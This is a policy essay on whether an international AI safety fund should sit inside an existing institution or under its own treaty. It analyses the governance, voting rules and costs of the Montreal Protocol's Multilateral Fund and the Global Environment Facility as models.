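# Where to Place an International AI Safety Fund: Inside an Existing Institution or Under Its Own Treaty

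## What an AI safety fund would do and what it means to place one

An international AI safety fund would pool money from several governments, and perhaps from philanthropies and companies, to pay for research and oversight that make advanced AI safer. Scientists and policy groups have been calling for one since at least 2024. No treaty has yet created such a fund, so any prediction of how it would work has to be inferred from older funds for the ozone layer, the climate and infectious disease.

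Governments that want an AI safety fund could ask an existing institution, such as the World Bank or a UN agency, to run it, or they could set up a new organisation that answers to the members of a treaty. The choice would change who governs the money, even if the donors and the sums were the same. Under one arrangement, World Bank staff write the yearly plan and donors endorse it. Under another, a board votes on each grant, and recipient states hold as many seats as donor states.

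### What the money would buy

In September 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) the participants asked states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to support independent research through a series of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". The money would go partly to basic safety research and partly to verification, meaning methods that let a government check a developer's test results and confirm that promised safeguards are in place, without exposing the developer's secrets. Later the same methods might let one state check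 another's claims, such as the size of a model it is training. The participants wanted many governments and philanthropists to pay, so that no single funder could compromise the research.

The published versions differ on how much money the participants wanted. In the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the funds would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The text in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema magazine, sets the target at a third. Neither version specifies where to place the funds. The participants proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, but they did not put the funds under it or describe who would sit on a board.

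The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda whose planning committee included scholars from Berkeley and Tsinghua, gives a better idea of what individual grants might cover. It includes measuring risk (audit techniques, secure testing facilities, assessments of whether people could lose control of a system), specifying and verifying a system's behaviour, and monitoring systems after release.

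A fund could also pay for independent evaluation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports general agreement, at a dialogue about the summer 2026 summits, that the world needs evaluators beyond the government-run AI safety institutes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies each put perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common pool, which would raise $50 million on $100 billion of spending. A third of research and development is more than 600 times that share, though of a different base. People who agree that a fund should exist may therefore have in mind anything from a modest grants office to one of the largest research funders in the world.

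The last candidate is help for states that cannot evaluate AI systems themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together. That leaves out every country without an institute, where a fund could pay to train and equip evaluators.

An AI safety fund is easily confused with a fund that spreads access to AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "AI development funds" through the UN, the World Bank and the regional development banks to finance research, infrastructure and public data where public money is short. The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, which emphasises capacity building, is also mostly an access fund. An access fund succeeds when more people can build and use AI, whereas a safety fund succeeds when fewer systems fail dangerously and outsiders can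 check developers' claims. One grant can serve both purposes, for example by training engineers in Nairobi to test models, but a board choosing between a data centre and a verification laboratory will need to know which kind of fund it is running.

### Why states would underfund it alone

The usual case for pooling the money is that AI safety is a global public good. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If a laboratory in one country finds a way to make models more reliable and publishes it, people everywhere are safer, including those whose governments paid nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay. So do companies, because they bear the cost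 of safety work but cannot capture most of its benefit.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because the costs come up front and competitors can use the results. As an alternative to public grants, the paper considers having governments require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual they jointly own, which would then have an incentive to fund safety research on behalf of them all. But insurers would have no reason to fund speculative techniques that don't apply to their policyholders' existing products, so that work would still need a public or philanthropic funder.

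Blomquist and colleagues identify several limits to the public-good argument. Published knowledge is open to all, but computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and whoever holds them can withhold them. Some safety work also makes models more capable, which gives a government grounds for keeping the results at home. And a great power may gain so much from safety that it pays for the work regardless of what others do, which makes free-riding matter less, though acting alone could also feed a race. The argument seems strongest for research that anyone may publish and weakest for tools with military or commercial value. A fund that pays for both will need rules about secrecy, which will be set by whoever writes the fund's other rules.

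Philanthropies currently fund part of the work on AI safety. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers monitoring for loss of control over AI, reports that most of this philanthropy comes from the United States, and some from the United Kingdom, and that staff, advisers and priorities tend to come from the same places as the money. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), writing about research that anticipates the misuse of AI in cyberspace, concludes that current funding is insufficient. More money from the same few places would reduce the shortfall but leave the funding geographically concentrated.

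### The parts of a fund

The World Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) describes how international funds divide their work. In a financial intermediary fund, the Bank looks after money that a separate board controls. The governing body, usually called a board or council, sets priorities and decides what to finance. The secretariat's staff prepare those decisions and run the fund from day to day. The trustee holds the money and pays it out on the governing body's instruction. Implementing agencies (the Bank calls them implementing entities) receive the money and carry out or supervise the projects.

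A fund may also have legal personality, which means it can sign contracts, own property, and sue or be sued in its own name. A fund without legal personality has to act through an institution that has it.

Different organisations can fill these roles. In October 2024 the World Bank was trustee for 26 financial intermediary funds, hosted the secretariats of 18 and was an implementing agency for 20. So eight funds kept their money at the Bank and their staff somewhere else. Hosting a fund means employing its secretariat and applying the host's own staff, procurement and legal rules to it. According to the World Bank's *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* page, the board of this Bank-hosted fund alone decides who gets money, but it chooses the executive director under the Bank's policies.

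Because governments can place each part separately, they face a range of arrangements, of which four are worth telling apart.

| Placement | Who allocates the money | Who supplies the staff | Who holds the money | Legal personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme inside a host | The host, under plans that donors endorse | The host | The host | The host's |
| Hosted fund with its own board | A separate board | The host | Usually the host | Usually the host's |
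| Treaty-controlled fund that borrows services | A board that answers to the treaty's parties | An existing institution | An outside trustee | Varies |
| Fully standalone fund | Its own board | The fund itself | The fund itself | Its own |

Programmes inside a host are by far the most common arrangement. Devex's *Does the World Bank have too many trust funds?* cites a Bank spokesperson's count of 337 ordinary trust funds and 27 financial intermediary funds. Under World Bank guidance, donors to ordinary trust funds "endorse work plans and budgets presented by the Bank", so they have a say in the plans, but the host drafts them.

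Complete independence is rare among large funds. The Green Climate Fund is a legally independent institution with its own secretariat and a board of 24, split equally between developed and developing countries, yet Climate Funds Update (2026) lists the World Bank as its trustee. Most donors to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pay its secretariat directly, and the secretariat passes the money to the World Bank, which is also its trustee. A fund can have an independent board but use another institution's staff, or have its own staff but keep its money in another institution's account, although negotiators sometimes argue about independence as though it were a single property.

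A host can also refuse to take the fund. The World Bank's *2018-2019 Trust Fund Annual Report* sets conditions for a new financial intermediary fund that serves a global or regional partnership. Donors must pool their money and coordinate their decisions closely, and a significant number of implementing agencies must carry out the work on a large scale. A fund that made research grants to thirty university laboratories might not qualify.

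### One grant, two routes

Suppose a university in Nairobi and another in Montreal want $10 million to develop a way to confirm the results of a company's safety tests without access to the model.

The rules of the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, can illustrate how a hosted AI fund would work. The board picks the priorities for a call for proposals, and the secretariat, made up of World Bank employees and staff on loan from the World Health Organization, drafts the call. The two universities cannot apply, because the Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) allows only approved implementing agencies to do so. The ten on the original list are all development finance institutions or UN agencies, though the board can accredit others. The researchers have to persuade an approved agency, say the African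 Development Bank, to take the project on. They also have to show that it benefits countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank, which a team based only in Montreal might struggle to do.

The secretariat then screens the proposal for completeness, and a technical panel with a core of up to 20 experts judges its merit and makes a recommendation. The board decides by consensus if it can. If it has to vote, the grant needs a double majority, meaning two-thirds of the contributors present (nine government seats and one for philanthropies) and two-thirds of a second group, which has nine seats for eligible countries and two for civil society. If all 21 members vote, the researchers need seven votes from the contributors and eight from the second group, so four opponents in either group can block the grant.

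Once the board approves, the secretariat notifies the trustee, and the trustee sends the African Development Bank a letter of commitment but no cash yet. In the glossary of the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, an allocation only sets money aside, a commitment turns it into a liability, and a cash transfer pays it. The African Development Bank requests the transfer under an agreement it has already signed with the trustee. After receiving the money, it signs its own contract with the universities, and the fund itself does not sign any of these documents.

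The African Development Bank is mainly responsible for checking the spending, under its own policies. It sends financial reports to the board through the trustee and progress reports through the secretariat. Neither the trustee nor the secretariat is responsible for how the agency uses the money. The board can act on allegations of fraud, but it relies heavily on what the agencies report.

A standalone fund could make the route much shorter. Its own staff would write the call and organise the review, and its board would vote under whatever rule the founders chose. The executive director would sign a grant agreement with the two universities in the fund's name. The fund's finance office would pay them or instruct a hired trustee to do so. The fund would appoint auditors and could itself take the universities to court if they misspent the money.

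A fund without a host would first have to write all the rules that a host already has. In 2018, three years after the Green Climate Fund became fully operational, it was still developing its own rules against money laundering, as Transparency International Kenya's *Tale of Four Funds* (2018) noted. The secretariats of three older funds followed the World Bank's rules.

An independent fund may also require applicants to go through intermediaries. IEEFA's *Enhancing Access of Developing Countries to Climate Funds* (2024) describes how proposals to most climate funds, including the Green Climate Fund, must pass through accredited organisations before they reach a board. A standalone AI safety fund can pay researchers directly if its founders want that, and its board can change the rule later without asking a host institution.

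### How to judge a placement

Control of a fund is the power to decide what its money buys. Graham and Serdaru argue in *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* (2020) that funding rules matter as much as votes. A donor who may earmark a contribution, restricting it to a chosen purpose or country, can steer a fund even if its board gives every group equal weight. In an AI safety fund, a government could accept a minority of the votes and still finance only the verification methods that suit it. A test of control therefore has to cover earmarking, who drafts proposals and who appoints the director, as well as how many seats each party holds.

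A fund is legitimate if those who pay for it and those who live with its decisions accept its right to make them. *Power, Responsibility, and Accountability*, a World Resources Institute study of ten climate finance mechanisms, treats legitimacy as a matter of perception and found governments divided. Rich countries preferred the institutions they had long funded and led, while developing countries distrusted those institutions and wanted new ones, even if that meant some duplication. Legitimacy matters in practice for an AI safety fund because a verification method is of little use if one of the two states relying on it believes that the other controlled the research.

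Representation concerns who has a seat and a vote. It overlaps with legitimacy, but a fund can give every region a seat and still lose the trust of the two or three states whose companies build the most advanced models. The climate and health funds mostly divide their boards between countries that give and countries that receive. That division fits AI safety badly because much of the expertise is in rich countries, so the largest donors might also be home to most of the grantees, while the benefits go to everyone. The founders of an AI fund might do better to divide seats between states with leading AI developers and states without them.

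Administrative cost is what a fund spends on running itself. The usual measure is the overhead ratio, which is the yearly cost of the board, secretariat and trustee divided by the funding approved that year. The Green Climate Fund's *Report on the execution of the 2025 administrative budget of the GCF* (2026) puts this yearly cost at $131.7 million, including the fund's independent oversight units. An office that costs $10 million a year has an overhead ratio of 5% if the board approves $200 million in grants and 20% if it approves $50 million, which is a reason for a small fund to share a host's staff. Hosts do charge for their services, though. The World Bank, for example, recovers the full cost of its services from the Pandemic Fund.

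Implementing agencies' fees need a separate line because they come on top of the budgets for the secretariat and the trustee. The South Centre (2013), a think tank of developing countries, found that agency fees at one climate fund run by the Global Environment Facility were 8.7% of the money allocated to projects. At that rate, the implementing agency for the $10 million grant would collect about $870,000.

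The other measure is start-up time, from the political decision to create a fund to its first approved grant. The date of the first payment should be given separately, since approved money can go unpaid for years. Climate Policy Initiative's *Independent High-Level Expert Group Review of the Vertical Climate and Environmental Funds*, prepared for Brazil's presidency of the G20, compared what four funds paid out with what they approved. The Global Environment Facility had paid out 76% of the money it approved, and the Green Climate Fund 31%. Some of that gap may reflect the kinds of project each fund supports, and a young fund with a growing portfolio will always look slow on this ratio. For AI safety, the delay itself could do harm. IFP reads a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies as a claim that those companies are close to fully automating their own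 research. A fund that took three years to make its first grant would be paying to study systems that developers had long since replaced.

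## The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and foams. In June 1990 its members, known as parties, adopted an amendment in London that created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of giving up those chemicals. The parties control the fund but rely on the UN and the World Bank for its staff and project managers. Founders of an AI safety fund would probably start from this model if they wanted the parties to a treaty to control the fund but didn't want to build a whole new organisation.

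### Why developing countries wanted a fund under the parties

In 1990 the parties accounted for over 90% of the world's production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, but about a hundred UN members had not joined. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told the London meeting that two of these countries had more than a third of the world's population and that such countries needed incentives to skip CFCs altogether (Ozone Secretariat, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). He evidently meant China and India. If both had built their refrigerator industries on CFCs, they could have cancelled out much of the other countries' cuts.

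The dispute over where to put the money had peaked in Geneva seven weeks earlier. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990), one delegation wanted a mechanism inside the World Bank, funded from the Bank's existing resources, with any further contributions voluntary. In response, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, joined China in calling for grants from a fund that the parties controlled, with the money added to existing aid.

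Developing countries objected to the World Bank proposal for two reasons. Factory conversions would have competed for money with roads and clinics, and donor countries would have held most of the power over the programme because votes at the Bank roughly follow shareholdings. The Bank's own representative partly sided with the developing countries, saying that the Bank could answer for the programme's success only if the funding was additional.

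Tolba separated the question of where to keep the money from the question of who would control it. The parties could keep it in the treaty's trust fund, in a new special fund, or in a facility the World Bank was then proposing (the future Global Environment Facility), but in each case they would set the policies and the basis for contributions. He also suggested treaty language that would require developing countries to cut CFCs only if they received the assistance.

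In London a major potential donor accepted the plan on the condition that the fund create no new bureaucracy, that the World Bank finance the investments, and that nobody treat the arrangement as a precedent. Developing countries still preferred to give the parties direct authority through an executive committee. The final text gave each side much of what it had asked for. The treaty's financial clause (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*) puts the fund under the authority of the parties, with the cooperation of the World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The clause's last paragraph leaves open what states may arrange for other environmental problems. India's representative said she would recommend that her government sign the amended treaty, and China's said he would recommend ratification.

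### Who can block a decision

All the parties meet once a year to set overall policy, the budget and each donor's share. An Executive Committee of 14 members decides how to spend the money. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, seven seats go to developing countries and seven to the other parties, and the chair alternates between the two groups every year. Each group picks its own members. The first committee included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico from the developing countries, and the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union from the other group.

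The committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority within each group. If all 14 members vote, it needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group.

| Developed members in favour | Developing members in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most developing members oppose it |
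| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |

Four members of either group can therefore block a project, as can any five members overall. No single country can, however much it pays. Because the rule counts only those who vote, abstentions can reduce the number needed to block. If two developed-country members abstain, for example, three of the remaining five can block a project.

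When everyone in the committee votes, the requirement for a majority in each group changes the result only if all of one group and exactly three members of the other vote in favor. Any proposal with 11 votes must have at least four from each group.

The rule matters far more in the full meeting of the parties, where developing countries greatly outnumber donors. Suppose 140 developing countries and 50 donors vote on the budget. A two-thirds majority is 127 votes, which the developing countries could reach without any donor. Because the rule also requires a majority of the donors, 25 of them can block the budget. A draft that negotiators considered in June 1990, kept by the Ozone Secretariat, would have let a two-thirds vote alone adopt the budget. Donors would have had good reason to insist on adding the requirement for a donor majority.

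The founders of an AI safety fund would need to be careful in copying this rule. If they split the board between states with leading AI developers and states without them, the first group might contain only the United States and China. A majority of two is two, so either country could veto any grant. To prevent that, the founders would have to widen the group, perhaps by admitting states that supply chips or host large data centres, or lower the threshold within it.

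### Borrowed staff and borrowed agencies

A small secretariat in Montreal reviews proposals and prepares the committee's meetings. The committee nominates the secretariat's chief officer and UNEP's executive director appoints them, but the officer reports to the committee. UNEP is also the fund's treasurer, or trustee. By the usual definition UNEP hosts the fund, although it has no vote on the committee.

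Four implementing agencies carry out most of the work. In the terms they adopted in 1990, the parties assigned research, data gathering and information exchange to UNEP; feasibility studies and technical assistance to UNDP; and the programme that finances the conversions to the World Bank. The terms also allowed other appropriate agencies to take part, and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) joined later. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* describes recent approvals worth $14 million across 22 countries, including projects for foam factories in Ecuador and refrigeration on Moroccan fishing boats.

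The parties worried that the agencies would bring their own priorities, and several developing countries had asked in London for financing without conditions. The interim fund's terms therefore allowed agencies to apply only considerations that were relevant to effective and economical projects and consistent with the parties' criteria. Agencies must also report regularly to the committee, which divides the money among them. Because there are four agencies, the committee can move work away from one that performs badly, which a fund with a single host cannot easily do. Each project also requires the consent of the country that receives the money.

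The committee also supervises individual projects closely. Under its terms, it must assess every request above $500,000, and developing countries can appeal to it over smaller ones. In practice it approves smaller projects too. UNIDO's 43 projects cost about $330,000 each on average. This supervision suits a fund whose projects are similar. A board of diplomats would find it harder to judge 43 proposals for machine-learning research, so an AI fund would probably have to leave more decisions to scientific reviewers.

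### What counts as a cost

Donors feared an open-ended bill, so the treaty limits the fund to paying "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty rather than carrying on as before. The 1990 list of these costs includes converting factories, buying patents and designs, retraining workers, retiring equipment early and, for a transition period only, the higher running costs of a substitute. Projects must use the most cost-effective option, and the committee takes into account any savings from a conversion. The fund doesn't pay for any part of the cost that a country gets funded elsewhere.

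A hypothetical refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment to handle a substitute coolant, and $50,000 of retraining. The substitute costs $100,000 a year more than CFCs, and the committee agrees to cover the difference for two years. The new line also saves $150,000 in electricity. The incremental cost is therefore $900,000 + $50,000 + $200,000 − $150,000, or $1 million. If the owner also wants to double the factory's output, the owner must pay for the expansion.

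The extra cost can be calculated because the factory would clearly have gone on using CFCs otherwise. Safety research at an AI company has no such baseline. A developer that already tests its models could present next year's tests as an extra cost of safety, and an outside committee would struggle to show that the company would have run them anyway. The rule of paying only extra costs could transfer more easily to a narrow duty under a treaty. For example, if the parties to an AI agreement promised to let inspectors verify large training runs, a fund could pay for a poorer country's inspectors, equipment and secure rooms, because the country would not have paid for any of them without the agreement.

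The Multilateral Fund has never had to run a general research programme. Its list of eligible costs includes research and development only as part of the cost of switching production to other chemicals. It also pays only for developing countries to comply with the Protocol, so the Montreal university in the earlier example would get nothing.

### Who pays and how much

Donors pay according to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN's regular budget. In 1990 some delegations wanted to charge countries according to their 1986 use of ozone-depleting chemicals, on the polluter-pays principle. The parties chose the UN scale instead and capped each country's share at 25%. Because developing countries paid nothing, the other shares had to rise, and Japan's went from 11.38% to 13.39%. The United States stayed at the 25% cap and owed $13.3 million of the $53.3 million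 due each year.

An assessed contribution gives a donor less influence than a voluntary one, since the donor doesn't choose the amount and can't easily attach conditions. The parties did leave donors some influence by letting them count their own bilateral projects towards up to 20% of what they owed, provided the projects met the fund's criteria. The committee checks those claims every year. An assessment also doesn't guarantee payment. The Soviet Union, which had the third-largest share, broke up before the end of the fund's first year.

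The parties fixed the interim fund at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. Contributions for 1993, the first year of the permanent fund, totaled $113.34 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The parties now replenish the fund every three years, after a technical panel estimates what developing countries will need. The sum for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By then the fund also covered cuts to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The parties had agreed to these cuts in Kigali in 2016.

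The latest round went less well. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* puts the panel's estimate of the funding needed for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Early on November 7, 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of that estimate. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new contributions and $335 million is carried over. The new contributions average $120 million a year, barely more than in 1993 even before adjusting for inflation.

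The Ozone Secretariat calls the $695 million adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates said it did not match real needs. Donors can point to the $335 million in unspent money carried over. EIA, an environmental campaign group, noted that during the 2025 talks the United States had repeatedly called the previous replenishment too high and predicted that the committee would approve little more than half of it. The carryover suggests that the fund had trouble spending its money, though that could reflect slow project preparation as much as low need.

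Equal votes give developing countries real influence over how the Multilateral Fund spends its money, but much less over how large it is. The voting rule lets them reject a budget as easily as donors can, but they would then receive no new money, while the donors would keep theirs. The founders of an AI fund with equal voting should expect the same.

### Overheads and speed

The fund pays for its own secretariat and for committee meetings, including the travel of members from developing countries. Implementing agencies receive fees, called support costs, under agreements with the committee. The replenishment totals combine all this with project money, so neither an overhead ratio nor a fee rate can be calculated from them. Borrowing staff and agencies spared the parties the cost of building a network of country offices, but part of every contribution goes to the agencies for their services.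 If approvals fell in proportion to the drop from $965 million to $695 million and the secretariat's budget stayed the same, the overhead ratio would rise by about 39%.

The fund started quickly for an organisation under a treaty, mainly because the parties didn't wait for the London Amendment to take effect. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and could not enter into force before January 1992, so the parties also set up an interim fund by a simple decision of their meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* gives the interim fund's start date as January 1, 1991, six months after the London meeting and two years before the permanent fund replaced it.

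The fund approved its first projects no more than two years after the political decision. In December 1992 a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom had paid $3.443 million, its full share of the projects and support costs approved up to June 1992 (Hansard, 1992). The British share was about 5.7%, which implies total approvals of roughly $60 million, a quarter of the $240 million the fund had by then, halfway through its three years. An AI treaty might take years to ratify, and a conference of its signatories could use the same device to make grants in the meantime.

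### Good design or an easier problem

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. On HFCs, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for plans in 91 countries. It is hard to tell how much of this success is due to the fund's design, because nobody can observe how the phase-out would have gone without it.

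The strongest evidence for the fund's design is that it brought in the countries that had stayed out of the treaty. China and India made money and technology central to their decision to join, and their representatives changed their advice once the amended text offered both. Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, credits the treaty's institutional capacity with much of its effectiveness, although she has an obvious interest in saying so. The parties' reviews were more mixed. In a 1996 decision published on the Ozone Secretariat's site, they welcomed the committee's improvements to the fund but also appointed four donor and four developing countries to identify what was still impeding technology transfer. The committee only recently separated evaluation more clearly from the secretariat's monitoring, by assigning it to a senior officer with what the Multilateral Fund describes as a more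 independent focus.

The problem was also unusually easy to finance. In 1990 the parties wrote into the treaty's preamble that the amount of money needed was predictable. They could predict it because a limited number of industries used the chemicals, manufacturers were already developing substitutes, and engineers could price the conversion of a factory. The panel expects the need to fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033–2035. There is no comparable estimate for AI safety, because nobody can yet buy a safe substitute for an advanced AI system and researchers don't know how much work it would take to invent one.

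AI comes closer to the ozone case in the number of producers. A few companies build the most advanced models, much as a few chemical firms made most CFCs, so a treaty would have few producers to monitor. However, a model can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike a CFC plant.

The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and AI governance may be in measurement. In 1990 the parties to the Protocol defined production as the amount made minus the amount destroyed or used up in making other chemicals, and limited it to 50% of each country's 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. The fund could therefore link each grant to the tonnes of chemicals a country would stop using. AI governance has no agreed unit for measuring danger. Computing power can be counted, but it measures the size of a model's training, not how safely the model behaves.

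Even figures in tonnes can be wrong when states report on themselves. Atmospheric measurements show higher emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of chemical plants, than countries have reported. The parties discussed the gap in Kigali in November 2026 and asked for more analysis. They also considered building more monitoring stations but could not agree on arrangements for the host countries, some of which worried about legal liability and control of their data. States would probably raise the same objections to outside inspection of AI laboratories, where the secrets are worth far more. AI inspection would also lack the ozone treaty's great advantage, which is that anyone with the right instruments can sample the air.

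In 1990 poor countries could demand equal seats because the phase-out might fail if they stayed out. In AI, the states whose refusal would do the most damage are those with the leading developers, and they are more likely to be asked to pay into a fund than to draw on it. Countries with no advanced AI industry would so have a weaker claim to half the votes. They might still have some leverage if they controlled something developers need, such as minerals, electricity or a large market, or if the treaty's founders wanted their signatures for legitimacy.

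## The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries, and six treaties now use it as a source of money. The World Bank was planning the GEF when the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up their own fund. The GEF stayed at the World Bank but later got its own governing Council. Governments negotiating over plastics and biodiversity still disagree about whether that made it independent enough.

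### From a pilot to a separate institution

France proposed the Global Environment Facility (GEF) in 1989. The World Bank, UNDP and UNEP launched it in 1991 as a pilot with about $1 billion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026). The Bank housed and administered the GEF, so it began as a programme inside an existing institution. Developing countries objected to the Bank's shareholder voting, as they had in the ozone talks, and called for a more democratic system.

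They had an opportunity to press the point in 1992, when governments completed treaties on climate change and biodiversity, both of which needed money to cover poorer members' costs. Both treaties called for the GEF to change, as did Agenda 21, the action plan of that year's UN conference on environment and development. Donors who wanted the GEF to finance the treaties probably had to give up some control. In March 1994 representatives of 73 countries accepted a new founding document, the Instrument. Its current text appears in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023).

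The pilot could keep approving projects until the new trust fund took over. Governments could likewise start an AI safety fund inside a host institution and settle its permanent rules later. But developing countries renegotiated the GEF when two new treaties needed a funder. Without a similar deadline, there might be little urgency to admit states left out of an AI pilot.

### The 1994 compromise

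The Council approves the GEF's policies, budget and programme of projects. It has 32 members, with 16 seats for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, and 2 for the countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents a constituency, a group of countries that share a seat. With 186 countries now participating, the average seat covers about six. An Assembly of all participants meets every four years to review general policy, and only the Assembly can amend the Instrument.

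The secretariat has an ambiguous status. Under the Instrument, the World Bank supports it administratively, but it must operate in a "functionally independent and effective manner". The Council appoints the chief executive for four years, renewable once, and can remove that person only for cause. The chief executive chooses and dismisses the staff, but they are hired by or on loan from one of the three original agencies. The Instrument contains no clause giving the GEF legal personality.

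A small dispute in June 2026 showed a limit to the GEF's independence from the World Bank. Several Council members thought the secretariat was spending too much on travel. The secretariat's travel follows World Bank policy, so the Council could set the budget but not change the rules. It therefore asked the secretariat to discuss changing them with the Bank, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

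The Bank is also the trustee, and in that role is still bound by its own articles and rules. The GEF has to ask the Bank's executive directors to authorise the Bank to manage each new round of money, as a draft resolution from GEF (2025) sets out. The Bank is also one of the GEF's 18 implementing agencies, so it can earn fees from projects paid for by a fund whose staff it supports and whose money it holds. The Council limits this conflict of interest by capping each agency's share of the portfolio, at 30% in the last funding period and 25% in the current one.

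Changing the Instrument is slow because the Council must recommend an amendment, the Assembly must approve it by consensus, and the trustee and the original agencies must then each adopt it under their own procedures. The GEF had to go through all these steps in 2023 to serve a new treaty on marine life in the high seas. The Bank can't choose the GEF's projects on its own, but it can delay a change to the GEF's purpose because it must adopt the amendment. An AI safety fund would probably need to change its remit more often than an environmental fund. Its founders could avoid this delay by keeping the remit out of any document that the host has to approve.

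### How donors or recipients can block a vote

The Council decides by consensus if it can. When it can't, any member may demand a formal vote, which requires a double majority. The countries in favour must make up at least 60% of all participants and must have given at least 60% of all contributions. Council members cast the votes of the countries they represent and can split them if those countries disagree.

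A proposal needs the support of 112 of the 186 participants. Suppose the four largest donors have given 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% of the money (invented figures), 45% in total, and the recipients in the table have given nothing.

| Countries in favour | Share of participants | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the four largest donors | 182 of 186 (98%) | 55% | Fails |
| All but the three largest donors | 183 of 186 (98%) | 63% | Passes |
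| All but 75 recipients | 111 of 186 (59.7%) | 100% | Fails |
| All but 74 recipients | 112 of 186 (60.2%) | 100% | Passes |

Donors and recipients can each block the other, but donors need far fewer governments to do so. Four finance ministries can agree on a position in one call, but 75 recipients need an organised bloc. On the ozone fund's committee, each donor's vote has the same weight, however much it has paid. The GEF rule also counts all participants, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

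The contribution vote counts everything a donor has given since the pilot, which favours the earliest donors. The GEF's funding rounds up to June 2026 total about $30 billion, and the pilot had another $1 billion. A new donor that gave $1 billion in the current round would supply more than a fifth of the money pledged so far but hold only about 3% of the contribution vote.

In an AI safety fund, this rule would favor early donors. If the United States and Britain paid to launch the fund and China joined five years later, China might need a decade of large payments to catch up. A fund with few donors would also risk giving one of them a veto, since any government that had paid more than 40% of the total could block any vote alone. The founders could avoid both problems by capping each donor's share of the vote and counting only recent contributions.

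### Six treaties, one Council

The climate and biodiversity treaties both adopted the GEF as an interim funding arrangement. The treaties on persistent organic pollutants, desertification and mercury later adopted it too, followed by the high-seas agreement. The GEF also provides the secretariat for the Adaptation Fund, which has its own board. By using the GEF, the parties to each new treaty avoided having to create a fund, and donors already knew from its rules how much control they would have.

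Most of these treaties have a conference of the parties (COP) that gives the GEF guidance. The climate treaty's COP decides on policies, programme priorities and eligibility, and the GEF Council must follow those decisions. But the COP does not appoint the chief executive, approve projects or decide how much donors pay, so it can rule out a kind of project more easily than it can get one funded.

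Donors do much of the planning in the replenishment talks. GEF's *Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2026) records that, for the latest round, contributing countries met with a few representatives of recipient regions, under co-chairs from the World Bank and the GEF. Besides the sum, the participants negotiate a programming document and policy recommendations, which they send to the Council together, according to a draft summary from GEF (2025). Recipients hold half the Council's seats, but by the time they vote on the plan, donors have already tied their pledges to it. The Council could reject the plan, but that would put the pledges at risk.

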